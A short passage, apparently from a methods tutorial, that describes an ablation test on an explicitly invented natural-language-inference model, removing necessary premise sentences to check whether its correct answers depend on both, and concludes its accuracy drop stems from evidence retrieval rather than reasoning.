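To check whether the model uses both sentences, the researchers take the 66 pairs that require two premise sentences and that the model labels correctly given the full premise. They then remove each necessary sentence in turn. For 45 pairs, removing either sentence changes the answer, while removing an irrelevant sentence changes it for only five. The model depends on both sentences for about two thirds of its correct answers (95% interval 56% to 78%). It gets the other 21 right without at least one of the necessary sentences, and some of these may be lucky guesses or the result of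 a sentence-level shortcut.

This invented model's accuracy falls mainly because it has difficulty finding the evidence among similar passages. If the researchers had stopped at the first table, they could have mistaken the fall for an inability to reason over passages.
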